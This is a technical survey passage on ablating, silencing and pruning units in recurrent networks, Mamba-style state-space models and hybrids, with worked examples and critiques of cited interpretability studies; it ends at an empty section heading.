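Proving that a unit is unused is hard, because far too many groups of units would need testing and the unit may matter for a task that nobody tried. Duplicated information is easier to demonstrate. Suppose three units each store +1 for one answer and −1 for the other. The output adds the three values and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the sign of the total decides the answer. The intact network is right 99.9% of the time. Accuracy is 97.7% with one unit silenced, 84.1% with two and 50% with all three. Silencing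 any one unit alone lowers accuracy by 2.14 percentage points, so the three separate losses add up to 6.4 points, but silencing all three together lowers it by 49.9.

### Units that respond but don't matter

In *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) silenced more than half of the units at once in networks modeled on the mouse cortex, without a significant loss of accuracy. They had recorded 626 neurons in the cortex's taste area over 23 sessions. The mice tasted a mixture of sugar and salt, waited about three seconds, and licked left or right depending on which ingredient was stronger. For each session, the researchers trained a recurrent network to make the same choices while about 17% of its units reproduced the activity of the recorded neurons.

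The 3,681 units were then grouped by what their activity followed at any point in the trial. About a quarter followed the concentration of an ingredient, about a quarter followed which ingredient was stronger, and about a quarter followed the coming choice. Some units belonged to more than one group, and 56.8% belonged to none.

Holding the largest group of units (56.8%) at zero throughout the trial did not significantly change accuracy, but holding any one of the three smaller groups at zero lowered it. The number of silenced units therefore can't explain the difference.

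Many of the dispensable units were still active during the task. About 29% of them responded to the taste and 23% changed their activity before the choice, so someone who only recorded them might have concluded that they mattered. Lang and colleagues silenced them all together, so the units can't simply have been compensating for one another. They also couldn't fully replace any of the other groups, since accuracy fell when any one of those was missing.

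The network did not need these units to choose left or right, but some of them had another function that the accuracy test did not measure. Training had made 353 of the 2,092 reproduce the activity of recorded neurons, and silencing them destroyed that match.

In other networks, the damage appears gradually as more units are silenced. Guglielmi, Albertini and colleagues (2026), in *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model*, trained 20 networks to reproduce the activity of 355 neurons from three areas of the macaque brain. Some of these were mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches someone else act. The team held increasing numbers of units at zero, with 50 random draws for each network, and tested how well a separately trained classifier could recognize the task condition from the remaining activity.

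Silencing five inhibitory units was enough to do significantly more damage than silencing five excitatory ones. Differences between excitatory mirror and non-mirror units appeared only when 8, 16 or 20 were silenced, depending on the brain area. Silencing single units would have missed these differences. The networks had no task beyond matching the recordings, so the results measure how recognizable their activity remained, not whether they could still perform a task.

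A network can also have many unnecessary connections even if it uses every unit. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 tanh units, then removed directions from the recurrent weights:

$$\hat W = W - a(a^\top W)$$

Here $a$ is a vector of length 1. All 100 units keep running, but they no longer receive recurrent input along $a$. Krause and colleagues ranked directions by how much removing them changed the network's next state, at points the network visits during the task. Adding up one of two noisy inputs needed only 15 of the 100 directions, and producing a sine wave needed 29.

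The standard for "enough" was fairly loose, allowing up to four times the full network's error. The number of directions needed also depended heavily on which ones were kept. Two example networks needed 88 and 86 when the directions kept were those that accounted for most of the variation in the weights. Each of the 15 directions can involve all 100 units, so the result doesn't mean that 85 units were unnecessary.

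### Memories that repair themselves

Four units are enough to show how later steps can correct an error. Let each unit take its next value from the average of all four, $\bar h_t$:

$$h_{t+1,i} = \tanh(2\bar h_t)$$

This network has two stable states, one with every unit at about 0.96 and one with every unit at about −0.96. Both are attractors, meaning that after a small disturbance the network returns to the state it was in before, so it can store one of two answers.

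Compare this with a perfect integrator, which adds its input to a running total and keeps the total when no input arrives:

$$h_{t+1,i} = \bar h_t + x_t$$

Start both networks with every unit at 0.96 and no further input, and silence one unit for a single step:

| Average of the four units | Attractor | Integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| During the cut | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1 step later | 0.89 | 0.72 |
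| 2 steps later | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 3 steps later | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The attractor network recovers completely, because the other three units restore the silenced unit's value, but the integrator permanently loses a quarter of its total. The integrator has to be able to store any number, so a total of 0.96 that has fallen to 0.72 is indistinguishable from a correct 0.72.

Errors in the stored quantity persist, but the integrator corrects errors that don't change the total. For example, if one unit is 0.2 too high and another is 0.2 too low, the average is unchanged and the error disappears at the next step.

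An attractor has limits too. Zeroing all four units erases the memory, and the network stays at zero. Setting three of them to −0.96 for one step makes the average negative, and the network then settles at −0.96, a stable state that represents the wrong answer.

Permanent silencing is a harder test than brief silencing. With one unit permanently at zero, the other three units in the attractor network settle at 0.86 and keep the memory. With two at zero, the remaining units fade toward zero and reach about 0.12 after 100 steps. The integrator loses a quarter of its total at every step with even one unit permanently at zero, and has less than 6% left after ten steps.

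### Recovery in trained networks

One of Krause and colleagues' networks chose correctly when its weights included only the 60 highest-variance directions. Adding the 61st made it give the same answer whether the correct choice was the first or the second. The two versions behaved very differently only in the region that the network passes through at the start of a trial. This early difference sent the activity toward the wrong endpoint, and the later dynamics never brought it back.

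Lang and colleagues silenced units for only the first or last 1.2 seconds of the 3.9 seconds between taste and choice. Silencing the concentration units early lowered accuracy, even though the network then had 2.7 seconds to recover. Silencing the choice units early did not significantly lower accuracy, but silencing them late did.

Silencing the choice units early in the trial didn't hurt accuracy at the end, perhaps because the units didn't matter yet or because the network had time to repair the damage. Final accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but the hidden state just after the silencing could. The early and late tests also silenced somewhat different units, because each covered only those that tracked the choice during its own time window.

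Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, tracked recovery directly, though after adding noise instead of silencing units. They trained agents to navigate mazes and play simple video games. Each agent repeated the same maze or level, keeping its hidden state from one attempt to the next. Once it had found a good route, its hidden state usually followed the same closed loop on every attempt.

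Li and colleagues added random noise to the hidden state at a single step. In most environments, the state soon returned to its loop. The distance between disturbed and undisturbed runs mostly shrank in trained networks, giving its logarithm a negative slope, and grew in untrained ones, giving a positive slope. In a perfect integrator, an error in the total would neither shrink nor grow, so the slope would be zero.

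Recovery took much longer in two games with moving opponents or prey, where the agent had to keep reacting to new situations. In the other environments, the repeated observations may have helped by supplying information that the noise had erased. Silencing also differs from noise because it always pushes a unit toward the same value and may last for many steps.

Returning to a stable loop does not guarantee correct behavior. Li and colleagues started one network from 100,000 random hidden states and fed it the same repeating sequence of observations. Most runs settled into stable loops, but only a minority of the loops produced the actions needed to generate those observations. Measuring only whether the state settled would therefore have counted many failures as recoveries.

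### Randomizing most of the starting state

Li and colleagues also tested which parts of the hidden state held the agent's knowledge of a maze. An agent that entered a maze with an empty memory most often took about 250 steps to settle on a good route. An agent given the hidden state from a run that had already settled on one most often took about 50 steps.

They then used canonical correlation analysis to find the directions in the hidden state that correlate most strongly with the agent's route. When they kept the leading directions and randomized all the others, the most common time was still about 50 steps. When they randomized only the leading directions, it returned to about 250. The leading directions therefore seem to hold the route information the agent needs.

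It is less clear that the other directions are unused, because Li and colleagues randomized them only once, in the starting state. The network then ran normally with every direction available, so it may have restored the randomized part within a few steps, which would fit its recovery from noise. Randomizing those directions at every step would show whether the agent can do without them.

### Networks trained on many tasks

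A unit can look useless because the experimenter tested the wrong task. In 2019, neuroscientists at New York University and elsewhere trained networks of 256 units on 20 tasks taken from animal research. The tasks included responding in the direction of a stimulus, responding in the opposite direction, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. An extra input indicated which task to perform.

The neuroscientists measured how much each unit's activity varied across conditions within each task, then grouped units with similar patterns. Removing one cluster mainly harmed performance on tasks that required responding away from the stimulus. Removing either of two others harmed decisions about one of the two kinds of stimulus. Someone who tested only responses toward a stimulus might have concluded that all three clusters were unnecessary.

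Different tasks share some steps, so the clusters don't correspond neatly to whole tasks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) traced the damage to these shared steps, which they call dynamical motifs. Removing one cluster harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. In these tasks, the network first stores a direction where it doesn't affect the output, then moves it to where it can.

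Driscoll and colleagues compared the intact and damaged networks' fixed points, the states in which a network would stay if its input didn't change. Removing the cluster changed the fixed points markedly during the response but not while the stimulus was present. The network could therefore process the stimulus normally and still fail later in the same trial.

An experimenter can also run one cluster without the others. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* describes both this test and the removal of a cluster, in networks whose units communicate by brief pulses. The experimenters removed a cluster by setting its outgoing weights to zero. They tested a cluster alone by keeping only its outgoing weights and cutting the input it received from other clusters.

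The two tests together can reveal duplication. If a cluster can do a task alone and the network can also do it without that cluster, another part of the network must be able to do it too. If the cluster fails when isolated, the result is harder to interpret, because the cluster no longer receives input it normally depends on.

### When tasks share units but not directions

Whether clusters appear depends strongly on the activation function, which turns a unit's summed input into its activity. Of the networks from 2019 that used ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, more than 80% had more than five clusters. About 80% of those that used tanh or a rectified version of tanh had only two, the minimum the method allowed.

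Saha and colleagues asked whether the tanh networks lacked separate parts for separate tasks or had such parts, but not ones made up of whole units. They trained networks of 256 units on 11 of the same tasks and concentrated on two that have little in common, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and picking the stronger of two stimuli.

They summarized the results with a double dissociation index. Suppose that silencing part A should harm task 1, and silencing part B should harm task 2. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be these intended drops in accuracy, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the unintended drops in each task when the experimenter silences the other task's part. The index is

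$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\ \min(s_1, s_2) - \max(u_1, u_2)\big)$$

For example, if the intended drops are 0.60 and 0.50 and the unintended ones are 0.05 and 0.10, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Because the index uses the smaller intended drop and the larger unintended one, a selective cut can't make up for an unselective one. A score of 0 can mean that neither cut did anything, or that both harmed the two tasks equally.

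Saha and colleagues first divided the units according to which task made their activity vary more. They then looked for directions that separated the tasks better, first requiring the directions to be perpendicular and then dropping that requirement:

| Part silenced at every step | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Perpendicular directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
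| Directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Silencing units in the tanh network caused more unintended damage than intended damage. Searching for a better way to divide the units raised the score only to 0.08.

An example with two units shows why this happens. Suppose their activity is $(a, a)$ in task 1, where the readout is their average, and $(b, -b)$ in task 2, where the readout is half their difference. Silencing either unit halves the readout in both tasks, so silencing a single unit cannot separate the tasks.

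Removing one direction of activity can disable one task and spare the other. Replacing both units' activity with their average leaves $(a, a)$ unchanged and turns $(b, -b)$ into $(0, 0)$, so only task 2 fails. If the average is instead subtracted from each unit, only task 1 fails. If 100 units shared the two signals in the same way, silencing one would remove only 1% of each task's signal. Both tasks would probably survive, even though removing the right direction could destroy either one.

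Removing one task's signal by orthogonal projection can distort another task's signal if their directions are not perpendicular. Suppose that task 1 produces $(a, 0)$ and task 2 produces $(b, b)$. Projecting out the direction $(1, 1)$ eliminates task 2's signal, but it also turns $(a, 0)$ into $(a/2, -a/2)$. The more flexible method converts the activity $h$ into new coordinates, $z = Qh$, one for each task. It then sets task 2's coordinate to zero and converts back with $Q^{-1}$, which leaves $(a, 0)$ intact.

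Saha and colleagues found that even this flexible method could not separate every pair of tasks. For two pairs that share much of their computation, the highest scores with directions at any angle were 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.

A stricter control used ten other tanh networks, which had to judge either the motion or the color of a stimulus. The learned directions scored 0.261 on average. Random conversions that stretched the activity by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and conversions trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. The separation therefore depends on structure that the networks already have, not just on the flexibility of the method.

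In those networks, as in Jiang's, removing a function required deleting several directions. One direction predicted the strength of the motion well, but deleting it lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%. Deleting 15 learned directions lowered accuracy by about 39% on motion and less than 4% on color.

### Backup parts that become active

Duplicated information can protect a function even if the remaining units don't change what they do. A function may also survive because some part of the network does more after the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in a transformer with 7 billion parameters (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023).

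McGrath and colleagues gave the model the beginnings of factual statements, such as one about the sport a baseball player played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with the output that layer produced on other prompts, then measured how much each remaining layer directly raised or lowered the score of the model's preferred next word. In their examples, a later attention layer raised the score more than it had in the intact model. Some feedforward layers that normally lowered the score also lowered it less.

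This compensation was only partial, but it can make a layer look less important than it is. If a layer normally adds 3 to the score and a later layer adds an extra 2 when the first is removed, the score drops by only 1. McGrath and colleagues had trained the model without dropout, a method that encourages backups by randomly switching off parts of a network during training, so the model had not learned to compensate that way.

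A recurrent network can do the same thing, with a later time step taking the place of a later layer. Let unit A copy a positive input $x_t$, and let unit B respond only if A was too low at the previous step:

$$A_t = x_t, \qquad B_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - A_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = A_t + B_t$$

Suppose the input stays at 1. After the first step, A is 1, B is 0 and the output is 1. If an experimenter silences A, the output drops to 0 for one step, then recovers when B rises to 1. Silencing B alone changes nothing, so B looks unused. But silencing both leaves the output at 0.

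This shows that a recurrent network can have backups of this kind, but not that trained networks usually do. Lang and colleagues and Li and colleagues found functions that survive silencing or noise, but neither group measured whether other units start contributing more to the output. An experimenter could test for this by measuring each remaining unit's direct contribution to the output at every step, before and after silencing. A unit would be a backup if its contribution rose in a way that restored the answer. A rise alone would not be enough. For example, the two number units in Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM inhibit each other, so silencing one could make the other more active, but the other unit stores the opposite grammatical number.

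### A small network that uses almost every unit

ARC's 16-unit network, which finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, seems to need nearly all its units. In the online discussion that followed its release, one analyst reported that almost every ablation lowered accuracy dramatically and concluded that the network used all its units. The analyst gave no figures for individual units, so it isn't clear how much the loss of accuracy varied among them.

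The part of the network that ARC's researchers worked out suggests why it is so fragile. Units 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. With the weights rounded, their updates are

$$h_{t,2} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1,2} + h_{t-1,4})$$
$$h_{t,4} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - h_{t-1,2} - h_{t-1,4})$$

Unit 2 holds the largest number before the current one, or zero if there has been no positive number. Unit 4 holds the amount by which the current number exceeds it. Adding the two gives the largest number so far. Here is what happens to that sum when the inputs are 1, 3 and 2:

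| | After 1 | After 3 | After 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Unit 2 silenced throughout | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Unit 4 silenced throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 4 silenced only at the second step | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Units 2 and 4 cannot replace each other because they hold different parts of the same quantity. Units 1, 6 and 7 use their values in their own calculations, so an error in unit 2 or 4 spreads to them.

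Whether the pair recovers from a brief cut depends on the later input. After the cut at the second step, the sum is 2 instead of 3. If the next number is 4, the sum becomes 4, which is correct, and one step later both units hold the same values as in the intact network. If no later number exceeds 3, the network never recovers the lost 3.

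## Silencing state units in state-space models

A state-space model carries a state from step to step, as the Elman network and the LSTM do. In most current designs, however, the coordinates of that state do not feed into one another, so silencing one of them is simpler, at least within its own layer. The update is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input and $y_t$ its output. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ how the input enters the state, and $C_t$ how the output reads it. No nonlinear function stands between the old state and the new one. In older models these matrices stay fixed after training. Mamba computes them from the input at each step, which lets it store some words and ignore others.

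The closest thing to a hidden unit is a state coordinate, a single entry of $h_t$. Mamba processes many signals, called channels, in parallel, and each channel has its own state coordinates. In the small Mamba networks that Jiang trained, each layer has 384 channels with 44 coordinates each, or 16,896 coordinates.

Researchers also silence directions in the residual stream, the vector that passes from block to block and to which each block adds its output. In Jiang's networks it has only 128 entries. The stream carries nothing from one token to the next, so silencing a direction affects later tokens only by changing what the blocks above store. A Mamba block returns its output separately from the stream, so the experimenter has to add the two to get the correct vector. Jiang found that the returned stream alone is one block out of date. The error was about 31% of the vector's length in the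 middle of the network and over 90% at either end.

### Zeroing one coordinate

In Mamba and many related models, $A_t$ is diagonal, so each coordinate follows its own equation:

$$h_{t,k} = a_{t,k}\,h_{t-1,k} + (B_t x_t)_k$$

The update for coordinate $k$ doesn't depend on any other coordinate. If the layer's input stays the same, zeroing coordinate $k$ therefore leaves the others unchanged and removes only that coordinate's contribution from the output. In an LSTM, zeroing one unit can change the others because the gates depend on every unit's previous output.

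Suppose a layer has two coordinates that keep 0.9 and 0.5 of their value at each step. An input of 1 arrives at steps 1 and 3, and the output is the sum of the coordinates:

| Output | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.00 | 1.40 | 3.06 |
| First coordinate hidden from the output at step 2 only | 2.00 | 0.50 | 3.06 |
| First coordinate set to zero at step 2 only | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
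| First coordinate hidden or set to zero from step 2 onward | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

As in other recurrent networks, briefly silencing a unit in a state-space model has a lasting effect only if the unit is silenced in the recurrent state, not just in the readout. If the silencing continues to the end of the sequence, both methods give the same output. In the LSTM agents that Lin and colleagues studied, however, the two methods had very different effects.

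The effects of silencing different coordinates also add exactly. If silencing one coordinate lowers $y_t$ by 0.3 and silencing another lowers it by 0.2, silencing both lowers it by 0.5. Any compensation has to happen after the signal leaves the recurrence.

The rest of the block brings the coordinates back together. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, write a slightly simplified Mamba-2 block as

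$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + \tilde x_t b_t^\top, \qquad y_t = H_t c_t, \qquad o_t = W_o\big(y_t \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_z x_t)\big)$$

The state $H_t$ is now a matrix with one row per channel. The decay $a_t$ and the vectors $\tilde x_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ all come from the layer's input. Zeroing one entry of $H_t$ changes one entry of $y_t$. The gate, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_z x_t)$, multiplies that change, so if the gate is zero, the change goes no further at that step. Otherwise $W_o$ spreads it across the whole output vector, which is added to the stream. The blocks above compute their decays and other coefficients from the altered stream, so zeroing the entry can change what they keep, write and read from then on.

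Some modern recurrent layers mix their state coordinates. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent part of the Qwen hybrid that Borobia and colleagues studied, subtracts part of the existing state before it writes something new. The amount it subtracts from one coordinate depends on other coordinates, so silencing one can directly change others.

### Fast and slow units in a timing task

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, silenced individual state coordinates in agents trained on a harder version of Lin and colleagues' timing task. Each agent received three stimuli of different lengths, from 10 to 50 steps, separated by 30-step delays, and had to pick the longest. Ten agents averaged 88.1% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing.

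Each agent's memory was a state-space layer with 50 coordinates. During a delay there is no input, so each coordinate just multiplies itself by a fixed complex number:

$$h_{t+1,k} = \lambda_k h_{t,k}$$

The size of $\lambda_k$ determines how quickly the coordinate fades, and its angle determines how far the coordinate turns at each step. The later layers receive a spike when the coordinate's real part crosses a threshold. A slowly turning coordinate may peak once during a delay, like a time cell. One that makes half a turn, from positive to negative, looks like a ramping cell. The range of speeds came from HiPPO, a standard initialization designed to compress an input's history, and training changed the multipliers by only about 9%.

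Lu and colleagues removed coordinates one after another in four agents, starting with the fastest in one series and the slowest in the other, and ran 25,000 trials at each stage. They could remove about 20 of the fastest coordinates with little loss of accuracy. When they removed the slowest first, accuracy fell steeply from the start. Both series removed the same number of coordinates at each stage, so each is a size-matched control for the other.

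The remaining coordinates kept updating as before because none of them depended on the missing ones. The damage must therefore have come from the later layers losing the missing coordinates' input, not from a disturbed recurrence.

A coordinate's speed of rotation limits the information about duration that it can provide to those layers. A coordinate that makes a full turn every 8 steps is at the same angle after 10 steps as after 50, so it cannot distinguish the shortest stimulus from the longest, but one that takes 100 steps per turn can. Fast coordinates might still matter for finer judgments, since the stimuli always differed by at least 5 steps.

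Lu and colleagues silenced each of the 50 coordinates in one agent, one at a time, and found that none significantly reduced performance, probably because coordinates with similar speeds carry similar information. Silencing coordinates 35 and 40 did the most damage, but neither was part of the sequence of time cells. As in Lin and colleagues' agents, whether a unit looked like a time cell was a poor guide to its importance.

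These trained agents also depend on slowly rotating coordinates that the task itself does not require. Lu and colleagues trained other agents whose coordinates could fade but not rotate. These agents scored about 87%, although their peaks covered only about 2.5 of the 30 steps in a delay.

### Removing the short convolution

Besides its state, Mamba has a much shorter memory, a convolution applied before each state update. For each channel, it takes a weighted sum of the current input and, in the usual design, the three before it. The convolution has few weights, but removing it can disable some abilities entirely.

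The equations suggest why. If we unroll the Mamba-2 update, the output at step $t$ is

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} (a_{s+1}\cdots a_t)\,\tilde x_s\,(b_s^\top c_t)$$

The vector $b_s$ works like a label on the stored content $\tilde x_s$, and the output retrieves content whose label matches $c_t$. Consider the sequence "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", where the right continuation is "3". The layer has to store "3" under the label "C", but without the convolution the content and the label at each step come from the same token. A window of two tokens lets them come from neighbors. (The original Mamba computes the label from the content, but it needs the neighboring token for the same reason.)

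In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested small Mamba networks on sequences with 32 letter-number pairs. The networks failed without the convolution or with a window of one token, and performance improved sharply once the window reached two. To locate the association in the intact networks, the researchers replaced the relevant letter with a wrong one and then restored the original activity at a single place. In nine of the ten networks with meaningful performance, restoring the first convolution's output one token after the number brought back the right answer. The convolution had already joined the letter and the number, so the recurrent state only had to retrieve them.

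A pretrained Mamba language model behaves similarly. *Induction* is the ability to continue a repeated pattern, predicting B after A because B followed A earlier. *Towards Universality* (2024) replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a text in which a different word had followed A. Replacing the recurrent state of layer 17 damaged the prediction of B most. The information entered that state one token after B, where the convolution had combined A and B. The experiment is good evidence about how the existing model works because it involves no permanent silencing or retraining, but it replaces a whole layer's state at a time rather than individual units.

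Jiang found that the convolution's importance varied with the task. Mamba networks without it scored 12.64 percentage points lower at tracking the order of three objects and 6.83 points lower on parity. They scored 4.04 points higher on bracket depth, but that difference was not significant. These differences appear to have been measured on sequences three times as long as those in training, where the full network scored about 75% on parity, so they may partly reflect how well the networks generalize to longer sequences.

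Bracket depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A state coordinate that does not decay can hold that count without an input that combines two tokens. Parity is harder for a single linear coordinate because its sign would have to flip at every 1 in the input, and Mamba's decay factors, which lie between 0 and 1, cannot flip it. The network has to solve parity some other way, and the convolution may help.

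These results don't conflict with Arora and colleagues' finding, because none of Jiang's tasks requires retrieving an item by its label. But Jiang trained separate networks with a window of one token rather than silencing the convolution in a trained network. These networks could learn another solution from the beginning, so, as with retraining after pruning, their success is little evidence that the ordinary network doesn't use the convolution.

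In a second task used by Arora and colleagues, a grammar determined which items belonged together, and these items could be several tokens apart. The ordinary Mamba networks still relied on the convolution. Networks trained without it learned to form the association in one layer and retrieve it in the next, much as a transformer does, and the largest of these networks gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%.

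Bondaschi and colleagues also retrained without the convolution and found no such alternative. Their one-layer networks had to predict sequences in which each token depended on the previous $k$ tokens, its context, with new probabilities in every sequence. To predict well, a network had to count which tokens had followed each context. The full network came close to the best possible predictions, and so did a version that kept the convolution but removed the gate and the nonlinear functions. The network failed without the convolution, whose window had to span at least $k+1$ tokens to hold a context and the token that followed it.

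### Silencing channels in a pretrained Mamba

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) came closest to a unit-by-unit search in a pretrained Mamba. They focused on layer 20 of a 24-layer model with 130 million parameters, where their measurements suggested that information passes through a bottleneck. They call the parts they silenced "subspaces", but there are 768 of them, which is the width of the residual stream, so each seems to be a single channel of the layer's output, not a state coordinate.

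Mohan and colleagues selected the 668 channels whose activity varied most, set each one to zero in turn, and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. Silencing any one of 435 channels lowered accuracy by at least 2%. Silencing any one of another 155 made little difference, and silencing any one of the remaining 78 presumably improved accuracy.

435 is a surprisingly large number of important channels. If the accuracy losses from silencing each one added up, silencing all of them would remove several times more accuracy than the model has. The channels must overlap heavily, or some of them must be noise. Repeating the search on new text would show which channels matter consistently.

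They then multiplied the activity of the 435 channels by 5 and that of the 155 by 2, and report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. The results on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, are hard to reconcile. They report a gain of 17.5% in the main comparison, but in a comparison of different steering targets the model scored 72.5% both before and after steering. In that comparison, steering random channels lowered the score to 67.0%, and steering "high-variance" channels lowered it to 33.5%, even though they had selected the 668 channels for high variance. The steering results therefore add little evidence that the selected channels have a special role.

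Mohan and colleagues also silenced groups of Mamba channels linked to factual knowledge. Perplexity rose for all nine kinds of fact they tested, by 46% for continents and 475% for capitals. In a transformer of similar size, silencing the corresponding groups lowered perplexity for seven of the nine. This suggests that the facts depend on fewer parts in Mamba, but ruling out a general sensitivity to damage would require silencing random groups of the same size.

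### What the recurrent state holds

Wang and Reid measured how small changes to the recurrent state affect the model's final activity on average, and used the result to turn any state into a ranking of words. The method needs no training on labeled examples. In Mamba-2, on all six kinds of task, the state revealed the unstated intermediate steps of a problem better than the residual stream did. On arithmetic, for example, the state scored 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.460 for the residual stream.

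One prompt asks about the northern border of the US state where the Space Needle stands. The prompt never mentions "Seattle", but the word ranks first in one block's state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 in every block while the model reads "its northern border", then returns at the end. The state does not always hold the intermediate answer, however. On a question about emeralds, the intermediate answer "May" appears late in the stream and never reaches the state's top 100, yet the model still answers correctly.

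After Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 read lists of up to 80 words, the top five predictions from their states included about seven earlier words. The same kind of readout found 2.1 in the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer. The states may hold information this method can't find, and the counts don't show that the model uses the words that were found.

Removing readable directions gave a very different result from reading them. Wang and Reid started with 37 questions that Mamba-2 answered correctly, and cut up to ten directions per block across the middle half of the network:

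| Removed | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| Readable directions in the state | 37 of 37 |
| Readable directions in the stream | 22 of 37 |
| Stream coordinates with matched variance (two controls) | 22 and 26 of 37 |
| Stream coordinate 2107 alone | 0 of 37 |

The state's readable directions look unnecessary, but they are a tiny part of the state, which has 5,120 rows in each block with the usual expansion factor of 2. The same information could remain elsewhere, as Jiang found for the stream by refitting probes.

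Coordinate 2107 is the only single unit here whose removal made the model fail, and it belongs to the stream, not the memory. It accounts for 85% of the stream's squared length on average. Removing it leaves a vector 39% as long, and the next block's normalization then makes every other entry about 2.6 times as large. This rescaling may be why the model fails, whatever information the coordinate carries. Holding the coordinate at its mean instead of removing it would be a better test. A similar coordinate in Mamba-3 was just as critical, but Mamba-1 kept 22 of its 27 correct answers without its largest coordinate.

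Edits to the state can nevertheless control what the models say. Wang and Reid improved the concept swap described earlier by using the size of the activity along the old concept's direction $a$ and ignoring its sign:

$$x' = x + |x^\top a|\,(b - a)$$

The edit uses the absolute value of $x^\top a$ because a negative value would otherwise push the activity away from the new concept $b$. When applied only to Mamba-2's state, the edit put the new concept among the top five next words in 258 of 335 trials. Reversing the push or using random directions did so in none.

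Making the model name a concept was much easier than making it reason with one. When a question required a further step from the new concept, editing Mamba-3's state produced the right answer in 16 of 90 trials. Editing the state and the stream together never produced the right answer.

The state can therefore carry information that affects the output, but each of these edits changes many coordinates in many blocks. Nobody seems to have silenced the state coordinates of a pretrained Mamba one at a time, as Lakretz and colleagues did with the units of their LSTM.

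### Models that combine recurrence with attention

In a hybrid model, the attention layers can access earlier tokens directly, so they might compensate for damage to the recurrent state. Borobia and colleagues found that perplexity in a hybrid Qwen model still depended far more on the recurrent layers than on the attention layers, but the model had three times as many recurrent layers. They also tested a design that runs Mamba-2 and attention in parallel, and perplexity again depended more on the recurrent part, so the number of layers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

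This result was not guaranteed. Borobia and colleagues cite earlier work on transformers that were converted after training to use linear attention, a form of recurrence. The converted models often bypassed the linear attention, so it could look useful while contributing little.

Wang and Reid also tested Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid that combines Mamba-2 layers with attention. Their method recovered only 3.1 earlier list words from its recurrent state, fewer than from any of the pure Mamba models, but it could not read what attention had stored. When they inserted a concept into the recurrent state and prompted the model to report it, Nemotron named it in 93 of 99 trials, compared with 4 of 99 for Mamba-2. Nemotron also kept 43 of 47 correct answers without the largest coordinate of its stream. Nemotron is much bigger and was trained differently, so these differences can't be attributed to attention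 alone.

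## Removing units for good and keeping accuracy

Pruning makes a network smaller and faster. The full procedure is to score the units, choose which ones to remove, delete them, correct the biases of the remaining units, retrain the network and test it again. Some recent methods skip the bias correction, the retraining or both.

### What has to go with a unit

An LSTM multiplies its gates, candidate and cell state entry by entry, so these vectors must all have the same length. If someone deleted one entry of the output gate in a layer of 1,500 units but left the cell state alone, the network would have to multiply 1,499 numbers by 1,500. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Intrinsic Sparse Structures within Long Short-Term Memory*, therefore treat all the weights of a unit as one group, to keep or delete together. For unit $k$, the group contains:

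- row $k$ of $W_i, W_f, W_o, W_g$ and of $U_i, U_f, U_o, U_g$, which compute the unit's gates and candidate (the matching bias entries go too)
- column $k$ of $W_i, W_f, W_o, W_g$, which carries the unit's output to every unit in the layer at the next step
- column $k$ of every matrix in the next layer that receives the unit's output

The network has two layers of 1,500 units each. A unit in the first layer has 12,000 incoming weights and 12,000 outgoing weights, half to its own layer and half to the second, so deleting it removes about 24,000 weights.

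Deleting scattered individual weights leaves every vector at its original length, and it saves less time than the share of weights removed would suggest. When Wen and colleagues removed 95% of a matrix's weights at random, multiplication became three to four times as fast rather than 20 times.

A state-space model with a diagonal recurrence has no recurrent matrix to trim. Deleting a state coordinate means deleting the weights that write to it and read from it, along with its decay rate if it has its own. Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026) point out in *GHOST* that groups of heads (blocks of channels) in Mamba-2 share those weights, so deleting a coordinate removes it from every head in its group.

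A direction that spans many coordinates is harder to delete than to silence. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, studied recurrent layers that store content under "keys" and retrieve it with "queries". They tried rotating the keys and queries and deleting the half of the directions along which these varied least. But the layer's short convolution has a separate filter for each channel, and rotation mixes the channels. In a DeltaNet model with 370 million parameters, perplexity rose from about 30 to more than 300,000. Deleting half of the original channels raised it only to about 32.

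### Moving the mean into the biases

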